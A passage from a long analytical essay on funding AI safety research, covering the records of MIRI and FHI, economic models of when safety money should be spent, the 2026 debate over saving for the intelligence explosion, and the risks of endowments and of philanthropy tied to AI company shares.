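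The theory is better at explaining when money arrived. FHI's funding rose after a bestseller, and MIRI's rose after an enthusiastic review. But MIRI's gifts in 2021 followed a failure, and the donors' new wealth more likely explains them. In these histories, a group's funding depended at least as much on its donors' wealth as on its own results.

FHI and Superalignment also had a weakness that Shleifer and Vishny's model leaves out. The trader in the model needs only cash, but the researchers also needed permission to hire or access to chips, which somebody other than the donor controlled.

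### What the early research was worth

The 2016 reviewers were probably right about how useful MIRI's mathematics would be. They expected it to be of little use if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, and ten years later all the leading systems use deep learning. Companies train and check these systems with methods that come mostly from machine learning and make little direct use of Agent Foundations.

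MIRI's insiders judge its work more kindly. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone from the institute called Agent Foundations "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of how AI agents behave. The same person thought the secret research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. Judging a bet by how it looked at the time is reasonable, but it would excuse almost any failure unless somebody had written down the odds beforehand.

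MIRI's concepts have lasted better than its theorems. Campos and Schiff note that researchers still use terms such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it), which MIRI and FHI did much to spread. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI was writing in depth about how to give an AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others were. Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed in 2016 that MIRI deserved some funding for this alone. The value of this early work is hard to estimate, because other people might have developed the same ideas once the problem became visible.

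The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) has the stronger record, and much of its value lies in the people it trained. Owain Evans and two of the institute's research scholars made a widely used test of whether AI models give truthful answers. At FHI, Katja Grace and others began the project that became AI Impacts. Other alumni went to AI companies, governments and new research groups. In its closing statement, FHI said that a major contribution was showing that rigorous research on such large questions was possible. Sandberg adds that for many of its subjects the institute was not the only early group, and that its associates often did most of the work.

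FHI's main backers spent about £4.4 million over eleven years on most of its influential early work, which looks cheap. MIRI has spent more than that in each year since 2019. But nobody has shown that either institute made a catastrophe less likely, and their defenders mostly point to their influence, which can do harm as well as good.

### Did early concern speed up AI?

Some of the people who took the early warnings most seriously went on to build the technology. Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to Peter Thiel, who became the first investor in the company, which Google later bought. Altman praised *Superintelligence* before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funding, and influencing the decision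 to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 included a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky.

henryaj adds that effective altruists were among the first to work out scaling laws, which predict how much a language model will improve with more data and computing power. These laws made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one model. henryaj also cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of Dario Amodei's time at OpenAI. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand chips, and Amodei insisted on using all of them for a single language model, though many of his colleagues doubted that it would work. He later left to found Anthropic, which has become one of OpenAI's main competitors.

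When the physicist Leo Szilard realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb, he urged his colleagues to keep their findings secret. He pressed for an American bomb only after he came to believe that Germany was building one. henryaj argues that people worried about AI went straight to building it, before it was clear that anyone else was racing.

Jacobin argues more broadly that interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), training on human feedback and models' written reasoning have all improved performance without making AI safe. Training on human feedback has clearly improved performance. But making AI safe is a high standard for judging these methods, since a method can reduce a danger without removing it.

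Had none of this happened, Google and the Chinese company Baidu would probably still have built large language models eventually, though perhaps some years later and with less urgency. Both had money and computers. In 2017, Google researchers published the design behind modern language models, and a team at Baidu described regularities much like the scaling laws.

A delay in AI progress would have been most valuable if people had used the time to prepare. But much of the growth in safety funding and public concern came after AI had visibly improved, so the field might have continued to receive several million dollars a year during a few more years of slow progress. Small groups would still have had longer to work before companies began to race, and governments longer to react.

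The charge is strongest against people who founded, funded or worked for frontier AI companies, because they can claim safety benefits only by assuming that someone less careful would have taken their place. It is weakest against the mathematics that Open Philanthropy's reviewers found unimpressive, because hardly anyone has used it to build anything.

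## Models of when safety money should be spent

An endowment protects a research group by holding back almost all of its money. MIRI plans to spend $8 million a year, and an endowment that spends 4 percent of its value each year would need $200 million to cover that. It would leave $192 million unspent in the first year. That may be sensible if the danger is a century away, but if it is five years away, most of the money will not be spent in time to help. Before choosing an endowment, a donor has to decide whether spending the money now or later would do more good.

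### Direct research, training and growth

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, begins with a reason to wait that he calls nearsightedness. People cannot see a distant danger clearly, so someone who starts early may study the wrong danger, the wrong part of it, or a problem that other researchers would have solved anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. MIRI's mathematics may be an example of research that was worth less because it was done early.

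Other work is worth more when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction prevents more wasted effort. Early training and management improvements bring benefits for longer. Recruiting can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord thought an early hour of it could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, with each step finished before the next begins. Ord was least sure about this last reason, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

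He therefore advised people to spend the next decade mostly on steering and growing the field, and to leave most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is real, earns academic respect or attracts recruits. His advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among the most prominent researchers, the median date was 2050. A student who started a doctorate in 2014 had plenty of time to contribute before 2040, but one who starts in 2026 may not have enough time if AGI is only a few years away.

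In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive. He compared work that would help if it came within 20 years, by 2035, with work that would help if it came in the 50 years after that. Most people thought the later period much more likely, but many more people would have the chance to prepare for it, whereas only those already working could prepare for the earlier one.

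Because nobody knows how hard the problem is, his model assumes that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it, so the value of extra work is again inversely proportional to the total. The value of work aimed at early AI, compared with work aimed at late AI, is

(p₁ / p₂) × (n₁ / n₂) × (r₂ / r₁)

where 1 stands for early AI and 2 for late AI. Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work it will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt asked a few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that late AI would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an extra hour spent preparing for early AI was worth about three times as much, even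 though early AI was much less likely.

He then tried the opposite assumption, that work done today attracts more work, so that adding 1 percent to a problem's past work adds 1 percent to its total from then on. The value of new work then depends on how much past work there is to add to. The median answer was that late AI had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. This makes work aimed at late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two results and tentatively favoured more work on early AI.

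The inputs were widely varying guesses from five to eight people. The first model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest answers and 153 with everyone's highest. But the structure of the argument doesn't depend on those guesses, and the probabilities have changed since. Someone who now thinks human-level AI is four times as likely before 2035 as after it would replace 0.22 with 4, which raises the first model's result from 3.3 to 60.

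Cotton-Barratt also gave a reason why too few people might prepare for early AI. Someone who correctly gives early AI a 1 percent chance and spends 20 years preparing for it will almost certainly look silly, because in hindsight the chance will seem to have been close to zero. People therefore avoid such work even when it is worth doing.

### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell made the best-known case for saving in philanthropy generally. Because other people's impatience raises interest rates, a donor who cares equally about people whenever they live can invest the money and help more people later. In the standard economic model of this choice, the best share of a fund to spend each year is

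s = r − (r − δ) / η

Here r is the yearly investment return. The discount rate, δ, measures how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay, and it includes the yearly chance that the money becomes useless. The parameter η measures how quickly the benefit of extra spending diminishes. When η is 1, each doubling of spending adds the same benefit.

At that value, the formula reduces to s = δ, so the spending rate doesn't depend on the investment return. A higher return makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes the donor richer and able to spend more now, and the two effects cancel. A donor with a discount rate of 0.5 percent should spend 0.5 percent of the fund a year. If the fund earns 5 percent, it keeps growing, and most of its spending happens far in the future.

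Under the same formula, donors should spend faster when they expect AGI sooner. Suppose that safety money becomes useless once AGI arrives, and that the chance of its arrival is the same every year. If the median wait is 50 years, a donor should spend about 1.4 percent a year, compared with 6.9 percent if it is ten years and 23 percent if it is three. Two donors can therefore agree about how philanthropy works but spend at different rates only because they disagree about δ.

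### Models built for AI safety

A constant yearly chance of AGI is a crude assumption, and money might still be useful after AGI arrives. Michael Dickens accounted for both points in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In his model, donors start with a fixed sum and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, investing the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If they have paid for enough research by the time it arrives, everyone survives and the donors can spend what is left on other good things. Otherwise, everyone dies.

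| Median wait for AGI | Best spending in Dickens's model |
|---|---|
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |
| About 30 years | Up to 3% a year |
| 10 years | 5% a year for a decade, then 1–2% if AGI has not arrived |

In Dickens's model, even donors who expect AGI in ten years should spend only about half their money in that decade. One reason is that a median of ten years leaves a 50 percent chance of a longer wait, and Dickens chose a distribution in which the wait could be very long. Another is that donors who survive value their leftover money. In an earlier version, leftover money was worth nothing, and donors spent far more each decade, sometimes everything they had. Dickens thought that version made the question too easy, because donors who can spend money only on safety work will obviously spend a lot on it.

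The model also assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly. This favours saving, because a donor who waits until the last decade can still buy all the research at once. When a reader asked about people instead of money, Dickens changed the inputs so that the field had 1 percent of the labour it needed and could grow by 20 percent a year through recruiting and training. With AGI expected around 2050, the model assigned everyone to growing the field until that date and some to research only afterwards. This resembles Ord's advice, taken to an extreme that would be disastrous if AGI arrived when expected.

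*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) concludes that funders should spend much faster. It models a funder that buys two things, research and influence over how companies develop AI. Both have diminishing returns, and influence gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. The chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, so the first dollars achieve little, the middle ones a lot, and the last ones little again. The funder wants only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well and places no value on leftover money.

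The table gives the best average annual spending for the rest of the 2020s, as a share of the funder's capital. Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the hard case in different places, so the table shows ranges for that case.

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

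They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 percent a year. Their best schedule does 39 percent better than spending a steady 4 percent a year if the problem is of medium difficulty and the median date is 2030, but less than 2 percent better if the problem is hard and the date is 2050.

Because the curve is S-shaped, the best plan depends on the size of the budget. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the field had $4 billion. With ten times as much, the best plan is to spend quickly and reach the steep part of the curve, while with a tenth as much, it is to save until the money can buy something that matters. A small field may therefore have a reason to wait even when time is short, provided its money grows fast enough to reach that amount in time.

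They also modelled a "fire alarm", a period in which everyone knows that AGI is about to arrive. If funders could spend a tenth of their money in the last six months, the value of the best plan rose by 36 percent. With their inputs, the best plan included slightly more early spending with an alarm than without one.

In Dickens's model, donors spend 5 percent a year with a ten-year wait, while in Cook and Corlouer's they spend 25 to 35 percent with an eight-year wait. Much of the gap probably comes from how the models value leftover money, since the spending rate in an earlier version of Dickens's model also rose when he gave leftover money no value. A donor who cares only about preventing an AI disaster is closer to Cook and Corlouer's funder, while one who also wants to cure diseases afterwards is closer to Dickens's.

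Neither model includes the risk that funders lose their money while waiting to spend it. In their post of 24 October 2022, Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders deciding when to spend, and FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days later.

#### One donor among many

Both models also assume that one funder controls all the money in the field. Trammell showed why this matters in 2021 by modelling donors who fund the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest version, the patient donors spend nothing at first and the impatient ones spend nothing later. The patient donors do best by saving at first because the impatient ones are already spending more than the patient ones think wise.

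Suppose a model is correct that a field with $10 billion should spend $1 billion this year, and one donor holds $1 billion of the field's money. If the other donors plan to spend $300 million, she would have to give $700 million, rather than a tenth of her money, to bring this year's spending up to $1 billion. If they plan to spend $1.5 billion, she should give nothing this year. This calculation ignores how the others might react to her, but it shows that the right amount for one donor can be anything from zero to most of what she has, even when everyone agrees on how much the field should spend.

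When Cook and Corlouer wrote, funders were spending well below the rate they recommended, so a single donor who accepted their model had reason to spend even faster than that rate. In 2026, the more important question is what the new donors will do.

### The dispute of 2026

The sums involved have become very large. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that a further $40 billion a year depended on two companies going public. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic has since listed. It has pledged 5 percent of its shares, and its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. AI safety will receive only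 part of this money.

That summer the philosopher Will MacAskill had argued that large donors should keep most of their money for later. He was speaking to Tom Davidson, his colleague at the research group Forethought, in its podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. MacAskill thinks an investor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply her money by 10 to 100, because markets have not yet priced it in. He also rejects the idea that AGI is a deadline for spending. He would spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion, when AI systems can do the work that organisations now struggle to hire people for.

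*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply published by the funding platform Manifund, reports that an unpublished draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give about 5 percent of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. The reply recommends 30 to 50 percent. For a budget of $10 billion, that would be $3–5 billion instead of $500 million.

#### Whether high returns justify waiting

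MacAskill's expected returns don't settle his case by themselves, although they seem central to it. The table applies the formula for s to a donor who expects AGI in about ten years and thinks her money will be useless afterwards.

| How quickly returns to spending diminish | Best yearly spending if investments earn 5% a year | If they grow tenfold in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (η = 0.5) | 8.9% | Nothing; waiting is always better |
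| Moderately (η = 1) | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Quickly (η = 2) | 6.0% | 26.5% |

Very high investment returns are a reason to wait only if a donor can spend a much larger sum later almost as effectively as a small one. If the returns to spending diminish quickly, the donor should spend faster, because she will soon have more money than she can use well. MacAskill's argument therefore also depends on either his claim that AI workers will remove the hiring bottleneck or his claim that money will stay useful after AGI. If the second claim is true, δ is lower and the formula gives a slower rate of spending.

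The middle row, where the best spending rate equals δ, shows more clearly how far apart the two sides are. Without investment growth, giving 5 percent by the end of 2029 is best if the chance that the money loses its use is about 1.5 percent a year, and giving 30 to 50 percent is best if that chance is about 10 to 20 percent a year. Neither side gave such a figure, but someone who thinks the chance is 10 percent or more has little reason to follow MacAskill unless she also expects returns to diminish slowly.

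#### Other donors' shares

Manifund first argues that most donors who believe in transformative AI already own AI shares. Suppose a donor gives $1 billion this year, half of all donations. If she waits, her money may grow to $10 billion. But by then new donors with another $100 billion a year may have arrived, and their money will also have grown tenfold because they hold the same kind of shares. Her $10 billion would then be 1 percent of the total instead of half. If a donor's impact is proportional to her share of the total, she would lose almost all of it by waiting.

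In this example, the tenfold growth cancels out because it happens to everyone. Waiting hurts the donor because new money arrives, so the argument depends on that forecast. It also assumes that the new donors will fund the same things. Even if only a tenth of their money went to work she cares about, her share would still fall from half to 9 percent. But a project that new donors avoid, such as criticism of the companies that made them rich, would stay neglected, and money saved for it would keep its value.

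A fall in AI shares would also change the calculation. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter had got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude but would have guessed higher. In such a crash, a donor who had saved in AI shares would lose her money at the same time as the new donors lost theirs. Another comment suggested that this might not matter, since funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That would be true if the danger had become remote, but if AI progress continued without the investors, safety groups would need the money even more.

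#### Time that money cannot buy

Manifund's second argument is that organisations need calendar time. A new group has to find out what to do, learn to work together and earn outsiders' trust, and a donor has to see some results before she knows what works. Giving now therefore creates better opportunities in one to five years. Manifund also thinks that good uses for money already exist on a large scale. It gives the example of election spending, which it expects to reach $20 billion for the 2026 American elections.

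MacAskill accepts much of this. He thinks donors should fund the best current opportunities, which he estimates at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the best spending will often be whatever prepares them to give faster later. Manifund replies that most ordinary grants already do this, because they build the organisations that later money will need. According to Forethought's description of the episode, MacAskill also worries that his whole argument may fail if learning to give well requires a sequence of real-world experiences, which no amount of AI labour can speed up. The need for such experience is the reason for starting early that Ord was least sure about in 2014, and the two sides now disagree largely about how much it matters.

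A large funder recently acted on similar reasoning in global health. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced on 30 November that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would bring forward their spending. Reid expected a dollar to save more lives now than later because many more donors would soon arrive, and he said that charities needed time to hire and expand before they could use larger sums. The main reason for the change was that Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to spend faster. Malaria has no deadline like AGI, so the decision shows that the arrival of other donors can be a reason to spend sooner even without a deadline.

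#### What the money is for

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected more bluntly, in a passage that a reader quoted under the Manifund post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that by the time MacAskill's donors spend their money, humanity will either have already lost or be winning with plenty of funding. In both cases, "the points of highest leverage will be gone". He added that investing in AI companies could make the problem worse by speeding them up.

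Carol N (2026), who wrote the Manifund post, answered that MacAskill and Mowshowitz want different things from the money. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, some of its possible futures are vastly better than others, and that steering towards the best ones is worth more than reducing the risk of extinction. On that view, there will still be important decisions to influence after AGI arrives. In a later Forethought episode, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill discussed how donors might spend money on AI workers during the intelligence explosion and delegate much of their giving.

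For a donor who wants to prevent an AI disaster, Mowshowitz is right about most of the money, because research on controlling AI systems has to be ready before someone builds a system that nobody can control. But he overstates the case by leaving out the intelligence explosion itself, which may last months or years. If the outcome is still open during that time, some money for extra computing power and AI researchers could be very valuable. MacAskill also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because they cannot use up the best current opportunities.

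### When to use computing power

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studied that period, though he modelled one company's computing power, not donors' money. In his model, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best experts. It initially uses 50 percent of its computing power to make its models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. A regulator can require more safety research but limits how much the company's customers lose. With no change, the chance of a catastrophic loss of control is 75 percent. Gan took that figure from an example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and did not offer it as a forecast.

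The table compares four plans. The last three cost customers the same amount in total and do not slow the company's progress.

| Share of computing power for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

Early safety research does better because whatever researchers learn reduces every later danger, so learning it sooner protects more. Customers also give up less, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models early on, and each hour of computing is worth less to them. Most of the benefit comes from a simple plan with one change of pace, and further fine-tuning adds only about one percentage point. When Gan started from a risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the last plan reduced it to 14 percent.

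The result depends on how productive safety research becomes as AI improves. In Gan's main case, better models make capability research ten times as fast by the end of the 18 months but don't speed up safety research. He found that the advantage of early work could reverse only if safety research became more than about 3.2 times as productive over the period, and even that might not be enough. MacAskill's argument relies on a similar point, since he expects AI workers to make late spending far more effective. The model also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months and that researchers learn as much from a given share of computing power early on, when the company has few chips, as they do later.

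The company in Gan's model differs from a donor because it cannot save computing power. An hour of computing that it does not use for safety research goes to customers or to building better AI systems, whereas a donor's unspent dollar can earn interest. So the model does not show that donors should give all their money at once, but it gives a reason to fund safety researchers well before the final stage, because a company that suddenly assigned a third of its computing power to safety would need people who knew how to use it.

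### A perpetual fund or a secure runway

The value of the $200 million endowment for a group like MIRI depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose its investments earn just enough to pay the group $8 million a year forever, and that the work stops being useful once AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 2 percent a year, the group will receive an average of 50 payments before then, worth $400 million. That is twice the original gift, although much of it comes decades later. If the chance is 15 percent a year, the group will receive an average of fewer than seven payments, worth about $53 million, and nearly three quarters of the gift will have achieved nothing for safety.

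With a runway of a few years, the group would use a much larger share of its money before AGI than with an endowment. For $24 million, the donor could guarantee the same group three years of work. If the chance of AGI is 15 percent each year, the group would on average use 86 percent of that money before AGI arrives. With a five-year runway, it would use 74 percent. For the price of one endowment, the donor could give three-year runways to eight groups of this size.

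Those years give a group much of the protection it needs against impatient backers. The Hughes investigators moved ahead of comparable scientists only after four or five years, and the gloom about AI forecasts in late 2025 lasted less than a year. A group with three years of money can also hire people who would not leave a good job for a one-year grant, and it does not have to spend its first year raising money for the second. Short timelines make multi-year funding more important, because a group that closes in 2027 may not have time to start again.

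Even a donor with short timelines should not promise all her money at once. If the chance of AGI is 15 percent each year, there is a 61 percent chance that it will not have arrived after three years and a 38 percent chance after six. If it has not, the groups that expected it sooner will look wrong and may find it hard to attract anyone new, so someone needs to have kept enough money to renew the good ones. In the simplest version of the spending formula, a donor who spends 15 percent of what remains each year and earns nothing on the rest would have 38 percent of her money left after six years, the same as the chance that it is still needed. If she keeps that reserve herself, she can stop funding a group that does bad work, but she can also lose confidence and stop funding a good one.

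## Funding structures compared

Any way of funding safety research leaves someone able to stop it. If that person can act quickly, bad work ends early, but so may good work that looks wrong for a while. If nobody can act for years, bad work continues along with the good. The table compares eight structures on this point, assuming typical terms.

| Structure | Who can stop the money | How soon | What happens if the work is bad |
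|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | The donor | Within a year | The donor declines to renew |
| Long unconditional grant | The donor, but only when it ends | After two to ten years | The group can spend the rest of the grant on it |
| Perpetual endowment | The trustees, by cutting what they pay out | In any year, though the fund remains | It can continue for as long as the trustees allow |
| Spend-down fund | The trustees | At any grant decision, and at the latest on the closing date | The closing date limits the loss |
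| Donor-advised fund | The donor who recommends grants | At any time | The donor recommends another group, or none |
| Foundation that holds company shares | The foundation's board, or a fall in the share price | At renewal, or within days of a crash | The board can stop it, but may judge it by the company's interests |
| Self-supporting firm | Customers and investors | When contracts end or cash runs out | It continues if customers still buy |
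| Payment after results | Whoever judges the results | Before paying anything | The researchers or their lenders bear the loss |

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets a tax deduction when she puts money in and can then wait as long as she likes before recommending who should receive it. She cannot take the money back, but no research group can count on receiving it.

A firm that sells safety products doesn't need donors. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic. But the natural customers for such a firm are AI companies, so its income still depends on the industry. Customers also want something they can use now, and none will pay for arguments that AI development should stop.

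When funders pay only for finished work, researchers avoid early reviews but still need money to live on until they finish. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, awarded $274,000 in prizes in 2022 for ideas about getting an AI system to report what it knows. Its judges could assess the ideas within weeks, but nobody could have said which would prevent a disaster.

### The price of permanence

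If a group spends B a year and its investments earn a return of r above inflation, the sum that pays for n years is

B × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r

For an annual budget of $10 million and a return of 4 percent, ten years of funding costs about $81 million. As n grows, the cost approaches B / r, so permanent funding costs $250 million. A donor who funds the work permanently therefore spends about $169 million on the years after the tenth, which are worth little to someone who expects AGI within a decade.

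| Time covered | Cost if investments earn 2% a year | 4% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $29 million | $28 million | $27 million |
| 10 years | $90 million | $81 million | $74 million |
| 30 years | $224 million | $173 million | $138 million |
| For ever | $500 million | $250 million | $167 million |

The rate of return barely affects the cost of a short fund, but the cost of a perpetual fund triples from the right column to the left. A donor who endows a group is therefore betting heavily on investment returns as well as on the group.

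A short fund has less time to recover from a crash, though. Suppose investments lose 30 percent in the first year and then earn 4 percent a year. The ten-year fund runs out after a little over six years, so its managers should keep most of it in safe assets. The $250 million endowment falls to $165 million after the first year's spending. It can no longer pay $10 million a year forever, but it could for another 27 years.

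True endowments, which the donor requires an institution to keep permanently, seem to be rare or absent among AI safety research groups. Many universities also have quasi-endowments, which they treat the same way but could choose to spend. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and makes grants, probably comes closest to having a true endowment. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, enough to fund its work from the returns. Unless he required the institute to keep the principal, the gift is a quasi-endowment.

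The Patient Philanthropy Fund is meant to last, but it does not support any particular group. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, started it in 2021 with about $1 million. Its managers plan to invest for decades or even centuries and to spend when they think the money will do the most for the long-term future. If the initial $1 million had doubled since then, it would cover about three months of MIRI's planned budget.

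### When endowments cut spending

Permanent capital does not guarantee steady spending, because trustees can cut payouts even though nobody can withdraw the capital. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2014) studies this at American universities that award doctorates. Its data run from the late 1980s to 2009 and cover the crash in technology shares after 2000 and the global financial crisis.

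Most of these endowments have a rule that should keep payments steady, such as paying out 5 percent of the fund's average value over three years. If a fund is worth $80 million, $90 million and $100 million in successive years, it pays out $4.5 million. If it then falls to $80 million, the average of the last three values is still $90 million, so it pays $4.5 million again.

Universities generally followed their payout rules after good years, but many paid out less than the rules implied after losses. In the working-paper version, Brown and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent investment loss reduced the same year's payout by about 8 percent, even though an averaging rule should have delayed the effect. Among the 69 endowments whose exact rules they knew, a loss equal to 10 percent of the university's yearly budget pushed the payout rate about half a percentage point below the rule, a cut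 of roughly a tenth from the usual rate of around 5 percent.

Economists had proposed that an endowment should work like insurance and pay out more when a university's other income falls. Brown and colleagues found little sign of this. They suspected that university presidents did not want to leave a smaller fund than they had inherited. The cuts in payouts came almost entirely from universities whose endowments were within 10 percent of their value when the president took office. The estimate rests on only about one observation in eight, those in that range, but the pattern is hard to explain by prudence alone. Legal limits on spending did not explain the cuts either.

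The cuts reduced the number of professors but did not change the number of administrators. Compared with similar universities, those that lost the equivalent of 10 percent of their budget had 2.9 percent fewer tenured and tenure-track professors that year, and lost a further 6.1 percent the next.

The trustees of a safety group could make the same choice. With $165 million left after the crash in the earlier example, they could either cut the budget from $10 million to $6.6 million and preserve the fund forever, or keep every researcher for 27 years. If the donor cares most about the next decade, the founding documents should explicitly allow the trustees to spend the principal. Otherwise, trustees who see a large fund as a success in itself could do much of the damage that impatient investors do in Shleifer and Vishny's model.

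### The Resolution grant

A donor can also guarantee part of a grant and hold back the rest. In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution (formerly Sequent), a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution said that $108 million of this was a base and that the other $52 million depended on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. It plans to use mathematical theory and experiments, with AI doing part of the research, to become more confident that AI systems will do what people intend.

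The conditions concern Resolution's staff and computing rather than its findings. A funder can count new researchers and hours of computing within months, while it may take years to judge a theory. Resolution can therefore still receive the $52 million if its results come slowly. But because the conditions reward growth, a small team that made a breakthrough without hiring might receive less than a large team that discovered nothing.

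The guaranteed base protects Resolution from early doubts for as long as the money lasts. If Resolution spent a hypothetical $40 million a year, the base would last two years and eight months and the whole grant four years. If Coefficient Giving pays the base in instalments, as funders of large grants often do, it keeps some practical power to intervene.

Resolution says it may also "find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". It can therefore report a failed approach as a useful finding, which gives its researchers less reason to hide failure. But this also means almost any outcome could count as success.

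Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. Resolution hopes to attract others after it has demonstrated success, so its next round of funding will depend on results, though this one mostly does not. Funding took six weeks from the initial conversation to confirmation. Speed is valuable to researchers who think superintelligence may be a few years away, but a funder who decides quickly has less time to spot a bad bet. With a guaranteed base, that mistake costs up to $108 million.

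Groups other than Resolution also have multi-year funding. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

### Fortunes that depend on AI shares

In July 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors might have about $400 billion for philanthropy, and thought they might spend 10 percent, or $40 billion, a year. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that rich people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 percent a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion. Asterisk published their conversation as *What should we do about all this AI money?*

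Anthropic listed its shares in November at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) estimates the charitable commitments of the company and its employees at roughly $136 billion at that price and $156 billion at $95. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes their value by about $1.6 billion. Coefficient Giving expects to commit a little over $1 billion, perhaps more, to AI safety in all of 2026.

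Anthropic's shares touched $73.85 in late November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December they had closed at $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). By the same arithmetic, the commitments were worth about $121 billion at the low and $197 billion less than two weeks later.

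Safety groups will receive only part of this money. According to Olson, Anthropic says much of its own safety research will continue inside the company, and that its new Public Benefit Fund is for other kinds of giving. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic keeps control of the money. The founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their shares is separate from the $156 billion. Anthropic's filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders cannot sell most of their shares for months.

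#### What a crash would do

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation shows the risk of depending on one industry. It held most of its money in shares of Hewlett-Packard and a related company. Its assets fell from about $13 billion at the height of the technology boom to less than $5 billion in 2002, and it cut its grants by more than half and dismissed staff. The foundation still exists, but a group that had hired people in 1999 relying on its grants could not wait for the shares to recover.

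An 80 percent fall from $119.68 would leave Anthropic's and its employees' commitments worth about $39 billion. That is still far more than the safety field spends in a year, so a crash would not necessarily shut the field down. Groups that have hired staff in expectation of gifts they have not yet received would be most at risk. If donors behave like the universities in Brown and colleagues' study, they will also cut their giving by more than their losses require, at least for a while.

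Donors might also doubt the danger most during a crash. If AI shares fell because progress had disappointed investors, people who warned of powerful AI would look wrong just as their backers became poorer. The FTX collapse, by contrast, took away grantees' money without giving anyone a new reason to doubt their research.

Mission hedging is a respectable reason to keep AI shares anyway. In 2017 the economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued that a foundation may do well to invest in the industry it opposes, because the foundation then has the most money when that industry is growing and doing the most harm. For AI safety, this works if danger and profits rise together, but not if AI companies lose money because of a price war, a financial crisis or a serious accident while the technology keeps advancing. Donors can't tell in advance whether a crash would also slow the technology, so they need some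 money that does not depend on AI.

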